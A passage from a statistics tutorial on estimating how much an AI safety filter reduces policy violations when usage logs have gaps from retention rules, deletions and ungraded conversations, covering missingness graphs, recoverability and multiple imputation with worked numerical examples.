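A training opt-out affects a different store of data. If consumers allow Anthropic to use their chats to improve Claude, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years, but only of chats they start or resume after switching the setting on. An analyst using this store gets a long history, but only of consenting users, and conversations that began before a user consented appear only if the user resumed them. De-identification may also remove the account's risk tier, the confounder that the back-door formula needs. Opting out keeps a chat out of the training store, but the ordinary service logs may still contain it, so the analyst has to know which store a dataset came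 from.

Whether the missing data are missing at random (MAR) depends on why people opt out. Country, plan and account age may explain much of the choice, but people who value privacy may also ask about different things.

When a user gives feedback on a conversation, for example with a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps that conversation for five years. A collection of these conversations over-represents answers that provoked a reaction.

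### Retention that depends on safety flags

The most troublesome gaps arise when the developer's own safety systems determine which records are kept. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It generally erases unflagged API traffic within 30 days, and does the same with chats that consumers delete. Flagged conversations therefore make up a larger share of older logs.

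A hypothetical API service handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 contain a violation. A classifier flags 80% of those 2,000 and 1% of the rest. After 30 days, the developer deletes the conversations that the classifier did not flag.

| Part of the month's log | Conversations | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, during the first 30 days | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Flagged, still there later | 2,580 | 1,600 | 62% |
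| Unflagged, deleted | 97,420 | 400 | 0.4% |

If the developer introduces a useless filter and compares this month's complete log with what remains from six months ago, the violation rate appears to fall from 62% to 2%, which few analysts would believe. A smaller error is easier to miss. Suppose half of the traffic comes from the API and the other half from a chat product that keeps conversations until users delete them, and few users do. The old log then contains 51,290 conversations and 1,800 violations, a rate of 3.5%. Since today's rate is 2%, the useless filter appears to have cut violations by 43%.

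Using only flagged conversations from both periods does not fix this. If a filter halves violations, the share of violations among flagged conversations falls from 62% to 45%, a cut of only 28%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. It is better to divide the number of flagged violations by the total number of conversations, which the developer may still have from its usage statistics. That rate falls from 1.6% to 0.8%, the correct cut of 50%. But this works only if the classifier catches the same proportion of violations in both periods.

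This requirement fails badly when the filter uses the same classifier that decides what to keep. Suppose the filter blocks every response that the classifier flags, and violations fall from 2,000 a month to 400, a cut of 80%. The classifier missed all 400, so the developer deletes them after 30 days, and the log past that point contains no violations. An analyst using that part of the log would report a cut of 100%. In the causal graph, the filter therefore affects both how many violations occur and which ones stay in the log.

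Such gaps formally qualify as missing at random (MAR) if the developer keeps a row for every conversation that records whether the classifier flagged it, because retention then depends only on observed data (the flag and the date). But the analyst still can't learn from the old log that 0.4% of unflagged conversations older than 30 days were violations, because the log no longer contains their text. The analyst has to estimate that figure from other data, such as the most recent 30 days, and assume that neither the users nor the classifier have changed since the older conversations.

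A random sample of unflagged conversations would make the estimate more reliable. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests under one of its arrangements, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. If the developer in the example kept a random 1% of unflagged conversations, the sample would contain about 974 conversations and around four violations. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 400 unflagged violations, though by chance the estimate could easily be 200 or 600. Since the developer also has the 1,600 flagged violations, an error of 200 would change the monthly total by only 10%.

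A developer could also grade a random sample during the first 30 days and keep the labels after deleting the text, if its privacy commitments allow. But without the text, nobody can regrade the conversations if the developer changes its policy or finds a fault in the classifier. The same problem applies to Anthropic's flagged chats between their second and seventh years, when the scores remain without the text.

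### Conversations nobody has graded

A stored conversation has no violation label until a person or an automated system grades it. For the models under its 30-day rule, Anthropic's automated systems assess the retained data, but by default no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after a flag. Human labels will therefore come mostly from flagged conversations, and an analyst who relied on them would get the same distortion as in the table above, even before any text is deleted.

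If the text has not yet expired, the developer can still fill in missing labels by running an automated grader on a random sample. It can also sample some groups at higher rates than others, provided the selection rule uses only recorded facts such as account tier. Labels prompted by user complaints are less useful because the complaints probably depended on the responses.

### Retention rules that changed during 2026

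A bank that had a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic could have been subject to four different retention rules in 2026. Before June, Anthropic stored none of the bank's conversations. If the bank adopted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic kept them for 30 days. From September the bank may have qualified for zero retention again, and since late November it has been able to hold the records itself.

Some of these changes came close to model releases. Anthropic placed Fable 5 under its retention rules on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 31 August, one day before it announced the temporary return to zero retention. Comparing violations under the two models could therefore also mean comparing two different sets of logged customers.

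The resulting error can be large. Suppose that regulated firms and other firms each have 50,000 conversations a month, with violation rates of 0.2% and 2%. In July the developer logs both groups and finds an overall rate of 1.1%. In September it introduces a filter that halves violations in both groups, and the regulated firms move to zero retention. The October log contains only the other firms, whose violation rate is now 1%, so the filter appears to have cut violations by 9% instead of 50%.

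Leaving regulated firms out of both months gives the developer the correct figure of 50% for the other firms, but no estimate for the regulated firms. To get one, it has to treat the log as the product of two missingness mechanisms, with the date as one of the causes of the response indicator, and assume that the filter works equally well for both groups. It should also extract both months' data at the same age, because a July log first opened in December would have lost its unflagged text.

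### Which gaps could be missing at random

| Source of missingness | What it depends on | Is MAR plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Customer's industry, contract and product; sometimes suspected misuse | Yes, given customer records, if suspicion plays no part; needs some logged customers of each kind |
| Customer-held logs | The same, plus whether the customer shares content | As above for the missing text; no for content that customers choose to share |
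| 30-day expiry | Age of the record | Yes, but older behaviour has to resemble recent behaviour |
| Retention after a safety flag | The classifier's reading of the content | Only if every conversation's flag status is on record; also needs a sample of unflagged text |
| Deletion by users | The user's reaction to the conversation | No |
| Incognito chats | What the user plans to ask | Doubtful |
| Training opt-out | The user's attitude to privacy | Possibly, given account data |
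| Feedback-only records | The user's reaction to the response | No |
| No grade | The developer's rule for choosing what to grade | Yes, if the rule uses only recorded data |
| Change of retention rules | Date, model and type of customer | Yes, if all three are on record and some conversations of each kind remain |

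## Missingness in the graph: what can be recovered

An analyst can sometimes estimate a mitigation's effect even when data are missing not at random (MNAR), depending on which variables cause which gaps. *Graphical Models for Inference with Missing Data* (Mohan, Pearl and Tian, 2013) proposed drawing those causes in the causal graph.

### Response indicators as nodes

A *missingness graph* adds two nodes for every variable with gaps. For the violation label V, these are a response indicator, R_V, and a proxy, V*, for what the log holds. V* equals V if R_V = 1 and is blank if R_V = 0. An arrow into R_V shows a cause of missing violation labels. If the developer grades high-risk accounts more often than low-risk ones, the graph has the arrow T → R_V. If users delete conversations because the chatbot gave them something forbidden, it has V → R_V. Normally no arrow runs from a response indicator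 to a data variable, because losing a label does not change what happened in the conversation.

Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, show how to classify missingness from the graph. Data are missing at random (MAR) if no variable with gaps has an arrow into a response indicator and no hidden variable affects both an indicator and a data variable. If the indicators have no connection to the data variables, the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). In all other cases, they are missing not at random (MNAR).

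The *target law* is the joint distribution of the data variables as they would be without gaps, here P(t, f, v) for tier, filter and violation. The *full law* is the joint distribution of those variables and their response indicators. Either law is *recoverable* if the graph and enough incomplete data would determine it. By ordinary probability,

P(t, f, v) = P(t, f, v, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | t, f, v)

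where R = 1 means that every value is recorded. The numerator comes straight from the complete records. The analyst's problem is the denominator, the chance that a conversation of a given kind leaves a complete record. The full law requires more, namely the chance of every possible pattern of gaps. Anyone who has the full law therefore has the target law too, but not the other way round.

### Three retention rules

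Suppose the developer in the running example deletes some of its 100,000 conversations. The analyst still knows from account data that high-risk accounts produced 20% of the original 100,000.

Under rule A, the developer keeps a random 50% of high-risk records and 90% of low-risk ones. The only arrow into R_V comes from T, so within a tier, violations and retention are independent. The log still has 400 violations in 8,000 filtered high-risk conversations, which is the correct 5%. The back-door formula becomes

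P(v | do(f)) = Σ_t P(V* = v | f, t, R_V = 1) P(t)

Taking P(t) from all accounts gives violation rates of 1.4% with the filter on for everyone and 2.8% with it off, as before. An analyst who takes P(t) from the retained records, only 12% of which are high-risk, gets 1.05% and 2.10%. The ratio of the two rates is still right, but only because the filter happens to halve violations in both tiers.

Retention can also depend on something the filter changes. Suppose the service refuses the request in 8,000 of the 16,000 filtered high-risk conversations, with no violations, and answers in the other 8,000, with 800 violations. Graders label every answer but only a tenth of the refusals. The violation rate is then 800 in 8,800, or 9.1%, among graded conversations, but 5% among all 16,000. Comparing only conversations with the same refusal status would not help, because the filter works through refusals.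 *Recovering causal effects from post-treatment selection induced by missing outcome data* (2023) gives a two-stage solution. The analyst estimates the violation rate for each refusal status from graded conversations, then averages those rates, weighting each by that status's share of all conversations with the same filter setting and tier. In this example, the rates of 10% for answers and 0% for refusals each get a weight of one half, which gives 5%.

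Under rule B, the developer keeps 90% of conversations with a violation and 30% of the rest, perhaps because it wants examples for training. The graph now has an arrow V → R_V. Among high-risk conversations, the log keeps 720 violations and 4,560 others with the filter on, a violation rate of 13.6%, and 360 violations and 1,080 others with it off, a rate of 25%. After weighting by all accounts, the overall rates are 3.92% with the filter on and 7.35% with it off. Both are far too high.

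The *odds ratio* within each tier is still correct. The odds of a violation are the number of conversations with a violation divided by the number without one. Rule B keeps violations at three times the rate of other conversations, so it triples the odds in every group, and the tripling cancels when the analyst divides one group's odds by another's. In the high-risk tier, the odds ratio for filter on against filter off is 0.474 in both the full and the retained data. Epidemiologists rely on the same fact in case-control studies, where they recruit people who have a disease and a sample of people who do not.

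Halving the violation rate gives an odds ratio of 0.474 here and 0.497 in the low-risk tier, because the odds ratio is closer to the ratio of rates when violations are rare. To recover the rates themselves, the analyst needs the retention probabilities or the overall violation rate. If the developer's code specifies retention probabilities of 90% and 30%, the analyst can divide 720 by 0.9 and 4,560 by 0.3 to recover the original counts, even though the data are MNAR.

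Rule C matches rule B when the filter is off, but keeps 30% of everything when the filter is on. This could happen if a detector marks violations for storage and the developer disables it wherever the filter runs. Both V and F now have arrows into R_V. The filtered rates are correct and the unfiltered ones are inflated, so the filter seems to have cut violations by 81%.

| Retention rule | Filter on | Filter off | Apparent cut | Odds ratio, high-risk tier |
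|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 1.40% | 2.80% | 50% | 0.474 |
| A: depends on tier | 1.40% | 2.80% | 50% | 0.474 |
| B: depends on violation | 3.92% | 7.35% | 47% | 0.474 |
| C: depends on violation and filter | 1.40% | 7.35% | 81% | 0.158 |

Rule B distorts the rates badly but the relative effect only slightly. Rule C distorts both, because retention depends on the outcome differently with and without the filter. If a developer changes what it stores when it launches a mitigation, it risks producing data like rule C's.

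### A recoverable MNAR graph

Some distributions can be recovered from MNAR data if their parts are estimated in the right order. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) describes a study in which some treated patients did not report their outcome and the researchers accidentally deleted a few treatment values. Because the deletions were random, the researchers can estimate the distribution of treatments from the records where treatment is known, and the distribution of outcomes for each treatment from the records where both are known. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution of treatment and outcome.

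Mohan and Pearl work through a harder graph, in which each of two variables affects whether the other is recorded. In the running example, suppose the log is missing some tiers as well as some violation labels. Staff look up and store the account's tier for 80% of conversations with a violation and 50% of the rest, so V → R_T. Graders label 50% of high-risk conversations and 25% of low-risk ones, so T → R_V. The analyst seems to need the missing violation labels to estimate the storage rates, and the missing tiers to estimate the grading rates.

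The way out is that neither indicator affects the other. Among *graded* conversations, the analyst can see that staff stored the tier for 80% of those with a violation and 50% of the rest, and these shares also hold for ungraded ones. Among conversations with a *known tier*, the analyst can see that graders labelled 50% of the high-risk ones and 25% of the low-risk ones. The formula is

P(t, v) = P(t, v, R_T = 1, R_V = 1) / [P(R_T = 1 | v, R_V = 1) × P(R_V = 1 | t, R_T = 1)]

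Here it is applied to the 32,000 conversations with the filter on.

| Tier | Violation | Complete records | Chance tier stored | Chance graded | Recovered count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | yes | 320 | 80% | 50% | 800 |
| High-risk | no | 3,800 | 50% | 50% | 15,200 |
| Low-risk | yes | 16 | 80% | 25% | 80 |
| Low-risk | no | 1,990 | 50% | 25% | 15,920 |

The recovered counts match the original table exactly. Dropping the incomplete records would have given a high-risk violation rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. The same calculation can be repeated for conversations with the filter off, and back-door adjustment then works as usual.

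### Self-censoring and colluders

When a variable affects its own response indicator, as V does under rules B and C, this is called *self-censoring* or self-masking. In the earlier example of deleted conversations, users removed half of the 1,920 conversations with a violation, leaving 960 violations, 98,080 conversations without one and 960 blanks in the log. The counts would be the same if there had been only 960 violations and users had deleted 960 harmless but embarrassing conversations. The true violation rate is 1.92% in the first case and 0.96% in the second, and no method could distinguish the two cases using these counts alone.

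A less obvious obstacle is the *colluder*, X → R_Y ← R_X, in which a variable and its own response indicator both affect whether another variable is recorded. Suppose a tool scores the severity of some requests, and graders tend to pick conversations whose requests look severe or have no score. The analyst can learn how severity affects grading among scored requests, but not among unscored ones, because their severity is unknown.

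Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser (2020) proved in *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data* that, if the graph has no unmeasured confounders, the full law is identifiable exactly when no variable causes its own missingness and there is no colluder. The proof assumes a form of positivity, meaning that every pattern of gaps has some chance of occurring for every kind of conversation. A rule that deletes all unflagged text after 30 days breaks that assumption even if the graph meets both conditions.

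This result matters for the next stage, imputation. *Multiple Imputation Guided by Full Law and Target Law Identifiability* (Karvanen and Tikka, 2024) proves that imputation can draw missing values correctly for every pattern of gaps only if the full law is identifiable.

The condition is stricter when there are hidden variables. Nabi and colleagues draw each hidden common cause as a double-headed arrow and define a *colluding path* as one from a variable to its own response indicator on which every node in between is a collider. One such path makes the full law unidentifiable. If an unrecorded privacy contract affects both whether the log has a severity score and whether anyone grades the conversation, it has the same effect as the colluder in the grading example. A hidden cause of data variables alone, such as a user's intent, creates no colluding path, but it may still confound the filter's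 effect.

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that a colluder prevents recovery of the full law but not necessarily the target law. In the severity example, suppose the tool scores a random subset of requests. The analyst can then estimate the distribution of severity from the scored requests, and the violation rate at each severity from conversations with both a severity score and a violation label. How graders treat unscored requests affects neither estimate.

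Nobody has yet found an exact criterion for when the target law can be recovered. Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, identified one structure that always prevents recovery, the *criss-cross*. Adding an arrow from R_T to R_V in the recoverable graph above would create it. This would happen if graders were also less likely to label a conversation whose tier is missing. The share of graded conversations with a stored tier would then no longer hold for ungraded ones, and the calculation would fail.

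These criteria concern what can be recovered for every distribution that fits the graph. Sometimes more can be recovered from a particular dataset. In an example from Mohan and Pearl, people's income affects whether they report it, but everyone's work experience is recorded and is related to income, so the analyst can solve a pair of equations for the missing distribution.

The same approach works for rule B if the developer deletes the text and label but keeps a row with the tier and filter setting for every conversation. Let a be the unknown share of violations kept, and b the share of other conversations. In the high-risk tier:

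- filter on: 720/a + 4,560/b = 16,000
- filter off: 360/a + 1,080/b = 4,000

The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, which gives all the original counts. *Full Law Identification under Missing Data with Categorical Variables* (2024) refers to a proof that a general condition of this kind, called completeness, is enough to recover the full law under self-censoring if there are no colluders. Completeness roughly means that the recorded variables vary enough with the missing one for the equations to have a single solution.

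For rule C, these equations would give a = 1.44. Since a developer cannot keep 144% of its violations, the analyst would know that retention does not depend on violations alone. If the tier has no direct effect on retention, the analyst can recover the correct answer by letting a and b differ by filter setting and using both tiers to solve for them. But the estimate is very sensitive to small chance differences in how many harmless conversations are kept. For filtered high-risk conversations, its standard error is nearly 300 on an expected 800 violations.

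### Recovering the effect without the whole distribution

A developer usually wants only the effect of the mitigation, which may be recoverable even if the joint distribution of all the variables is not. Suppose a logging fault loses the filter setting for half of filtered conversations and a tenth of unfiltered ones, while tiers and violations are fully recorded. The filter setting then causes its own missingness. Among conversations with a known setting, 21% have the filter on, compared with 32% of all conversations, and the graph gives no general way to correct this. The violation rate for each combination of tier and setting is still correct, because within each combination the fault is independent of violations. Weighting those rates by each tier's share of all conversations gives the correct overall violation rates for the two settings, 1.4% and 2.8%.

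*Missing data and cluster graphs* (Scott, Valdano and Assaad, 2026) shows that the same can happen when experts know only how groups of variables are related. In one of its graphs, do-calculus yields a formula for the effect although the joint distribution is unrecoverable. The paper also reports simulations on a different graph, where the joint distribution was recoverable but the data were MNAR. As samples grew, methods that wrongly assumed random missingness did not converge to the correct joint distribution, but their estimates of the causal effect did converge to the true value. In small samples, dropping incomplete records gave the most accurate effect estimates. These results depend on the graph, in which the missingness happened not to bias the comparison of interest, so they don't justify dropping incomplete records in general.

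Missing confounder values are more of a problem. In *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023) studied ten graphs typical of epidemiology, with missing values in the treatment, the outcome and some confounders. Assuming no hidden common causes of the response indicators, they found that the average effect is recoverable in the three graphs where no variable causes its own missingness. They proved that it is unrecoverable when the treatment and a confounder each cause their own missingness, whether or not the outcome does too. They conjectured that it is also unrecoverable in the graphs where only the outcome causes its own missingness.

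All these graphs assume that a missing value does not change what happens next. In an automated service it often does, because the software needs a default for blank fields. *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts* (de Aguas, Henckel and colleagues, 2025) extends missingness graphs to such cases by labelling an arrow with the circumstances in which it operates. Its motivating example is medication for schoolchildren, where parents and doctors may decide differently if a child has no earlier test score.

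The extra detail can make an effect recoverable. Suppose the tier is missing for 10,000 high-risk and 10,000 low-risk conversations, and the service switches the filter on for a random half of them because it has no tier to use. The tier cannot confound the comparison within this group, even if high-risk users deliberately hide the information behind the rating, which makes the tier self-censoring. The group's raw rates, 2.75% with the filter and 5.5% without, therefore measure the effect correctly. For the other 80,000 conversations, adjusting for the recorded tier gives 1.06% and 2.13%. Averaging the two groups by size gives overall rates of 1.4% with the filter and 2.8% without. An ordinary missingness graph cannot express that the tier affects the filter only when the service has it.

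De Aguas and colleagues also point out that the analyst must now choose between two effects: the effect if no data had been missing, and the effect in the system as it runs, including its defaults. These would differ if, for example, the chatbot also answered more cautiously whenever it had no tier. A developer that wants to know what the filter achieved last month needs the effect with defaults included, while one about to repair its account records may care more about the effect with no data missing.

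### Do-search

For larger graphs, finding these formulas by hand is slow and error-prone. Do-search, the program that Tikka and colleagues wrote to combine surveys and experiments, also accepts data with missing values. The user supplies a graph, the target and a list of the available distributions. The program applies the rules of do-calculus and probability to each distribution and adds every new result to the list, until it derives the target or can derive nothing new. For missing data, two further rules let it set a response indicator to 1 and then replace a proxy with the true variable.

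Under rule A, one successful search would go as follows:

1. Start from P(T, F, V*, R_V), and condition to get P(V* | T, F, R_V = 1).
2. Replace V* with V, since the two are equal when R_V = 1.
3. Remove R_V by Rule 1, because the tier and filter setting separate it from V.
4. Finish with back-door adjustment for the tier, as in the example without gaps.

The number of distributions to consider can grow as fast as 4^d for a graph with d nodes, because each variable can be measured, set, conditioned on or left out. Each variable with missing values adds two extra nodes. With three complete variables the limit is about 64 distributions, but if all three have missing values, the graph has nine nodes and the limit is about 262,000. Karvanen and colleagues suggest grouping similar variables to keep the search manageable.

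If the search fails, the analyst can add a possible data source to the list and rerun the search before collecting any data. For rule B, a random audit that measures the overall violation rate would be enough. The retained records give the correct distribution of tiers and filter settings among conversations with a violation and among those without, so only the proportion of conversations in each group is missing.

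With missing data too, a failed search does not prove that no formula exists. The program also does not apply methods that depend on numerical values, such as solving equations for the retention rates.

### Which assumptions the log can test

An analyst with a row for every conversation can check some claims about retention. If retention depends only on the tier, the share of records kept within a tier should be the same whether the filter is on or off. Under rule B, the share for high-risk conversations is 33% with the filter on and 36% with it off. With thousands of conversations in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the analyst can reject a graph in which the only arrow into R_V comes from T.

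But the analyst cannot be sure which arrow to add. If the filter setting affects retention directly, the data are MAR and the correct violation rates are 3.92% and 7.35%. If violations affect retention, the rates are 1.4% and 2.8%. Both explanations fit the log perfectly. There is some evidence for the second, because it needs only two retention rates to match the totals in all four combinations of tier and filter. The first uses a separate rate for each combination, so it would have fitted any totals.

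Nabi and Bhattacharya call a model *saturated* if it places no restriction on the observed data, so the data can never reject it. One saturated model assumes only that no variable causes its own missingness once all the other variables and missingness indicators are fixed. An analyst therefore cannot use the log to test that assumption in isolation, even though the full-law criterion depends on it more than on any other.

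Stronger assumptions added to a saturated model can be testable. In the recoverable example, where each variable causes the other's gaps, the analyst assumed that neither response indicator affects the other. Together with the estimated chances of storing the tier and grading, this assumption implies that 9,862 of the 32,000 filtered conversations will lack both values. The assumption would be wrong if the log had 12,000 such conversations, and would pass the test if it had about 9,862, but only if there is no self-censoring.

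Other tests require reweighting. Suppose an analyst believes that violations do not affect whether the log records a conversation's risk tier. Graders label 50% of high-risk conversations, 10% of low-risk ones and 20% of those with no tier. Simply comparing graded conversations with and without a violation would be misleading, because grading depends on both the tier and whether it is missing, which makes R_V a collider. Nabi and Bhattacharya instead weight each graded conversation by the inverse of its chance of being graded, here 2, 10 or 5, so that the weighted sample represents all conversations. If the analyst's belief is correct, tiers in that sample will be missing equally often for conversations with and without violations. With many incomplete variables, the tests run in sequence and each has fewer usable records than the last, so they become less likely to detect a false assumption.

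The analyst needs to know how the gaps in the logs arose to judge the assumptions that can't be tested. A developer can read its own retention code to see whether keeping a conversation depends on a violation detector, but it can't check users' reasons for deleting a conversation in the same way.

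## Multiple imputation: filling the gaps and pooling the answers

The recovery formulas above differ from graph to graph, and many require a rate for every combination of variables. A real log may have dozens of useful columns, and most combinations of their values will appear in few conversations or none. Analysts therefore usually use multiple imputation, which fills the gaps so that they can run the same analysis they would have run on a complete log.

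When a conversation is gone, the analyst predicts its violation label, a yes-or-no value, and does not try to reconstruct the text. The prediction uses whatever is left in the row, such as the account tier, filter setting, date, product and safety flags.

### Chained equations

Suppose the log has gaps in the violation label, the tier and the filter setting. A common method, *chained equations*, deals with one variable at a time. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, describe the algorithm, which would run as follows here:

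1. Choose a prediction model for each variable with gaps. For yes-or-no values this is usually logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds.
2. Fill every gap provisionally with a random draw from the recorded values of the same variable.
3. Take the first variable, say the violation label. Fit its model to the conversations that have a label, using the recorded or provisional values of the other variables as predictors.
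4. Shift the fitted coefficients at random, by amounts that reflect their standard errors.
5. Use the shifted coefficients to calculate each unlabelled conversation's probability of a violation, and draw its label with that probability.
6. Do the same for the tier and the filter setting. This completes one cycle.
7. After 5 to 20 cycles, keep the latest values as the first completed dataset. Go back to step 2 for each further dataset.

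Step 4, which is easy to overlook, gives each dataset its own plausible violation rate. If graders labelled 1,600 filtered high-risk conversations and found 80 violations, the estimated rate is 5%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the true rate could well be 4.5% or 5.5%. Without step 4, every dataset would use exactly 5%, and the datasets would differ less than the evidence warrants.

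The random draw in step 5 is essential when violations are rare. No group in the running example has a violation rate above 10%, so the most likely label for every ungraded conversation is "no violation". An analyst who filled each gap with the most likely label would impute no violations.

Filling each gap with a single random draw would give roughly the right violation rate but too small a standard error, because the analysis would treat the drawn labels as if graders had assigned them. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (Wang, Stuart and Barnatchez, 2026) simulated studies in which 40% of treatment values were missing. With single imputation, fewer than 90% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, whatever caused the gaps. Multiple imputation brought coverage close to 95% as long as the data were MCAR or MAR.

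### Rubin's rules

In each completed dataset, the analyst applies the back-door formula and takes the logarithm of the *risk ratio*, the violation rate with the filter on for everyone divided by the rate with it off. Suppose five datasets give −0.62, −0.70, −0.75, −0.66 and −0.72, each with a variance (the squared standard error) of 0.010. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combine them as follows:

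- The pooled estimate is the mean of the five, −0.69.
- The within-imputation variance is the mean of the five variances, 0.010.
- The between-imputation variance measures how much the five estimates differ. Their squared distances from −0.69 add up to 0.0104, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of datasets) gives 0.0026.
- The total variance, for M datasets, is within + (1 + 1/M) × between. Here that is 0.010 + 1.2 × 0.0026 = 0.0131.

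The standard error is the square root of 0.0131, or 0.115, so the 95% interval for the log risk ratio runs from about −0.91 to −0.47. Exponentiating gives a risk ratio of 0.50, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.63.

An analyst with only the first imputed dataset would have reported 0.54 (0.44 to 0.65), and one with only the third would have reported 0.47 (0.39 to 0.57). Both intervals are too narrow because they omit the between-imputation variance, which can't be estimated from a single dataset.

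Five datasets keep the arithmetic short, but a real analysis needs more. Repeating this analysis with new random draws would typically move the pooled estimate by about 0.02, the square root of 0.0026/5. Austin and colleagues report a rule of thumb that the number of datasets should at least equal the percentage of incomplete records, and say that 20 to 100 is now common. In their example, 78% of 8,338 heart-failure patients lacked at least one value, so they made 78 datasets.

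That example also shows that imputation can make estimates more precise. Only 1,806 patients had complete records, but most of the others lacked just a cholesterol reading, and all had a known outcome. By using everyone, Austin and colleagues got narrower confidence intervals than they did from the complete records alone. Imputation has the same benefit for a usage log if many conversations have a violation label but no account tier.

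### What the imputation model must contain

An imputation model has to include every variable in the final analysis, even those unrelated to why values are missing. Suppose graders label a random half of the 100,000 conversations in the running example, and the analyst imputes the other labels from the account tier alone. The imputed violation rate among high-risk accounts will be 6%, the tier's average, whether or not the filter was on. Mixing these labels with the real ones pulls the filtered rate up from 5% to 5.5% and the unfiltered rate down from 10% to 8%. The same happens among low-risk accounts, so overall the filter appears to cut violations by 30% instead of 50%.

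If the filter setting has gaps, its imputation model must include the violation label. A setting imputed without the label is unrelated to violations within each tier, which again dilutes the effect. The label is therefore needed even though using the outcome to guess the treatment can look circular. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, leaving the outcome out biased the estimated effect by about −46% when only the covariates affected which treatment values were missing. When the outcome also affected which values were missing, the bias was −68%, and fewer than 1% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. Including the outcome removed almost all of the bias in both cases.

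The imputation model also has to allow for the same interactions as the analysis. If a filter works better on high-risk accounts than low-risk ones, a model without an interaction between filter and risk tier will generate labels in which this difference is too small. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with strong interactions, omitting them cut the coverage of multiple imputation to about 60%.

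Curved relationships cause the same problem. *Multiple Imputation DOCtor*, a guide to the statistical package midoc, has a simulated example about mothers' age and children's weight in which 41% of outcomes are missing. The coefficient for the curve was 0.86 in the full data. Imputing the outcome with a curved relationship gave an estimate of 0.84, but imputing it with a straight line gave only 0.54.

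Statisticians call the imputation and analysis models *compatible* if a single joint model of all the variables could imply both. Exact compatibility is not always necessary. Analysts usually estimate risk ratios with a log-binomial model, which assumes the treatment multiplies the risk by a constant. Standard software, however, imputes yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which assumes the treatment multiplies the odds by a constant. Sullivan, Lee and colleagues (2017) set out to test whether this mismatch causes bias in *Multiple imputation for handling missing outcome data when estimating the relative risk*. The mismatch would matter little in the running example, because the odds ratios in the two tiers are nearly equal.

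### Auxiliary variables

If only the violation label has gaps, imputing it from the tier and filter setting gives essentially the same answer as dropping the ungraded conversations, because the imputed labels add no information beyond the graded conversations in the same group. To gain anything from imputation, the analyst needs *auxiliary variables*, which help predict missing values but are not used in the final analysis. Safety flags are the obvious candidates in AI logs. They resemble the proxy outcomes in *Multiple imputation using linked proxy outcome data resulted in important bias reduction*, where researchers took substitute measures of a missing outcome from another database.

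Refusal status can also serve as an auxiliary variable. In the earlier example of filtered high-risk conversations, graders labelled every answer but only a tenth of the refusals, so the violation rate was 9.1% among graded conversations instead of 5%. An imputation model that includes refusal status should fill in "no violation" for nearly all of the 7,200 ungraded refusals, bringing the rate back to 5%. But the final analysis must not adjust for refusal status, because the filter works by causing refusals.

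Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of auxiliary variables in multiple imputation*, tested this distinction between mediators and other auxiliary variables. They took a variable that affects both the outcome and the gaps, and compared including it in the imputation model with adjusting for it in an analysis of complete records. When only the outcome had gaps and the variable was not a mediator, both methods came within 10% of the true average effect. When it was a mediator, imputation stayed within 10%, but adjustment was off by more than 20%. In simulations modelled on a study of cannabis use and mental health, with gaps in several variables, adjusting for a mediator was off by more than 50%.

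Nearly every version of imputation was also biased when the treatment affected whether its own value was missing and a non-mediator affected both the outcome and that missingness. When several variables had gaps, ordinary regression-based imputation was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One draws missing values that are consistent with an outcome model that includes non-mediator auxiliary variables. The other uses regression trees, which repeatedly split the data into groups and so pick up interactions without the analyst specifying them. On the real cannabis data, the methods gave effects between 0.22 and 0.32 with standard errors of about 0.14, so the choice of method mattered less than the small sample.

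Some auxiliary variables can make imputation worse. *Multiple Imputation DOCtor* recommends leaving out those that predict whether a value is missing but not the value itself. These can increase the bias from MNAR data, according to Curnow, Cornish and colleagues (2024) in *Multiple imputation using auxiliary imputation variables that only predict missingness*. *Multiple Imputation DOCtor* also warns against colliders. Session length would be a collider if both hostile users and business customers whose contracts prevent storage had longer sessions. Including it would create an association between hostility and missing labels. The bias from including a collider was slight in the guide's example, but it could be larger where the effect of interest is weak.

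Auxiliary variables often have gaps too. *Analyses using multiple imputation need to consider missing data in auxiliary variables* reports simulations in which these gaps made auxiliary variables less effective at reducing bias. When the complete records already gave an unbiased answer, adding an auxiliary variable whose own gaps were MNAR introduced a bias of up to 17% of the effect.

*Estimating conditional means under missingness-not-at-random with incomplete auxiliary variables* (Mathur, Seaman and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for logs in which the outcome is the only analysis variable with gaps. If the data are still MNAR after the analyst includes every complete auxiliary variable, adding incomplete ones cannot make a method that assumes MAR correct, except by coincidence. The proof assumes that every pattern of gaps can occur for every kind of record. Mathur and colleagues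 propose using complete records to estimate the outcome at each value of the auxiliary variable, then averaging over that variable's distribution where it is known. The earlier example of a tool that scores the severity of a random subset of requests uses the same calculation.

### When correct imputation is possible

Under MAR, an analyst can use records where a value is present to learn how to fill the gaps where it is missing. Under MNAR, the pattern of gaps is also informative about the missing values. If staff are more likely to store the tier of a conversation with a violation, a missing tier is evidence that there was no violation. An imputation method should therefore draw the missing values from their distribution given both the recorded values and the pattern of gaps. Karvanen and Tikka call a method *conditionally complete* if it does this for every pattern of gaps, and they prove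 that such a method exists if and only if the full law is identifiable.

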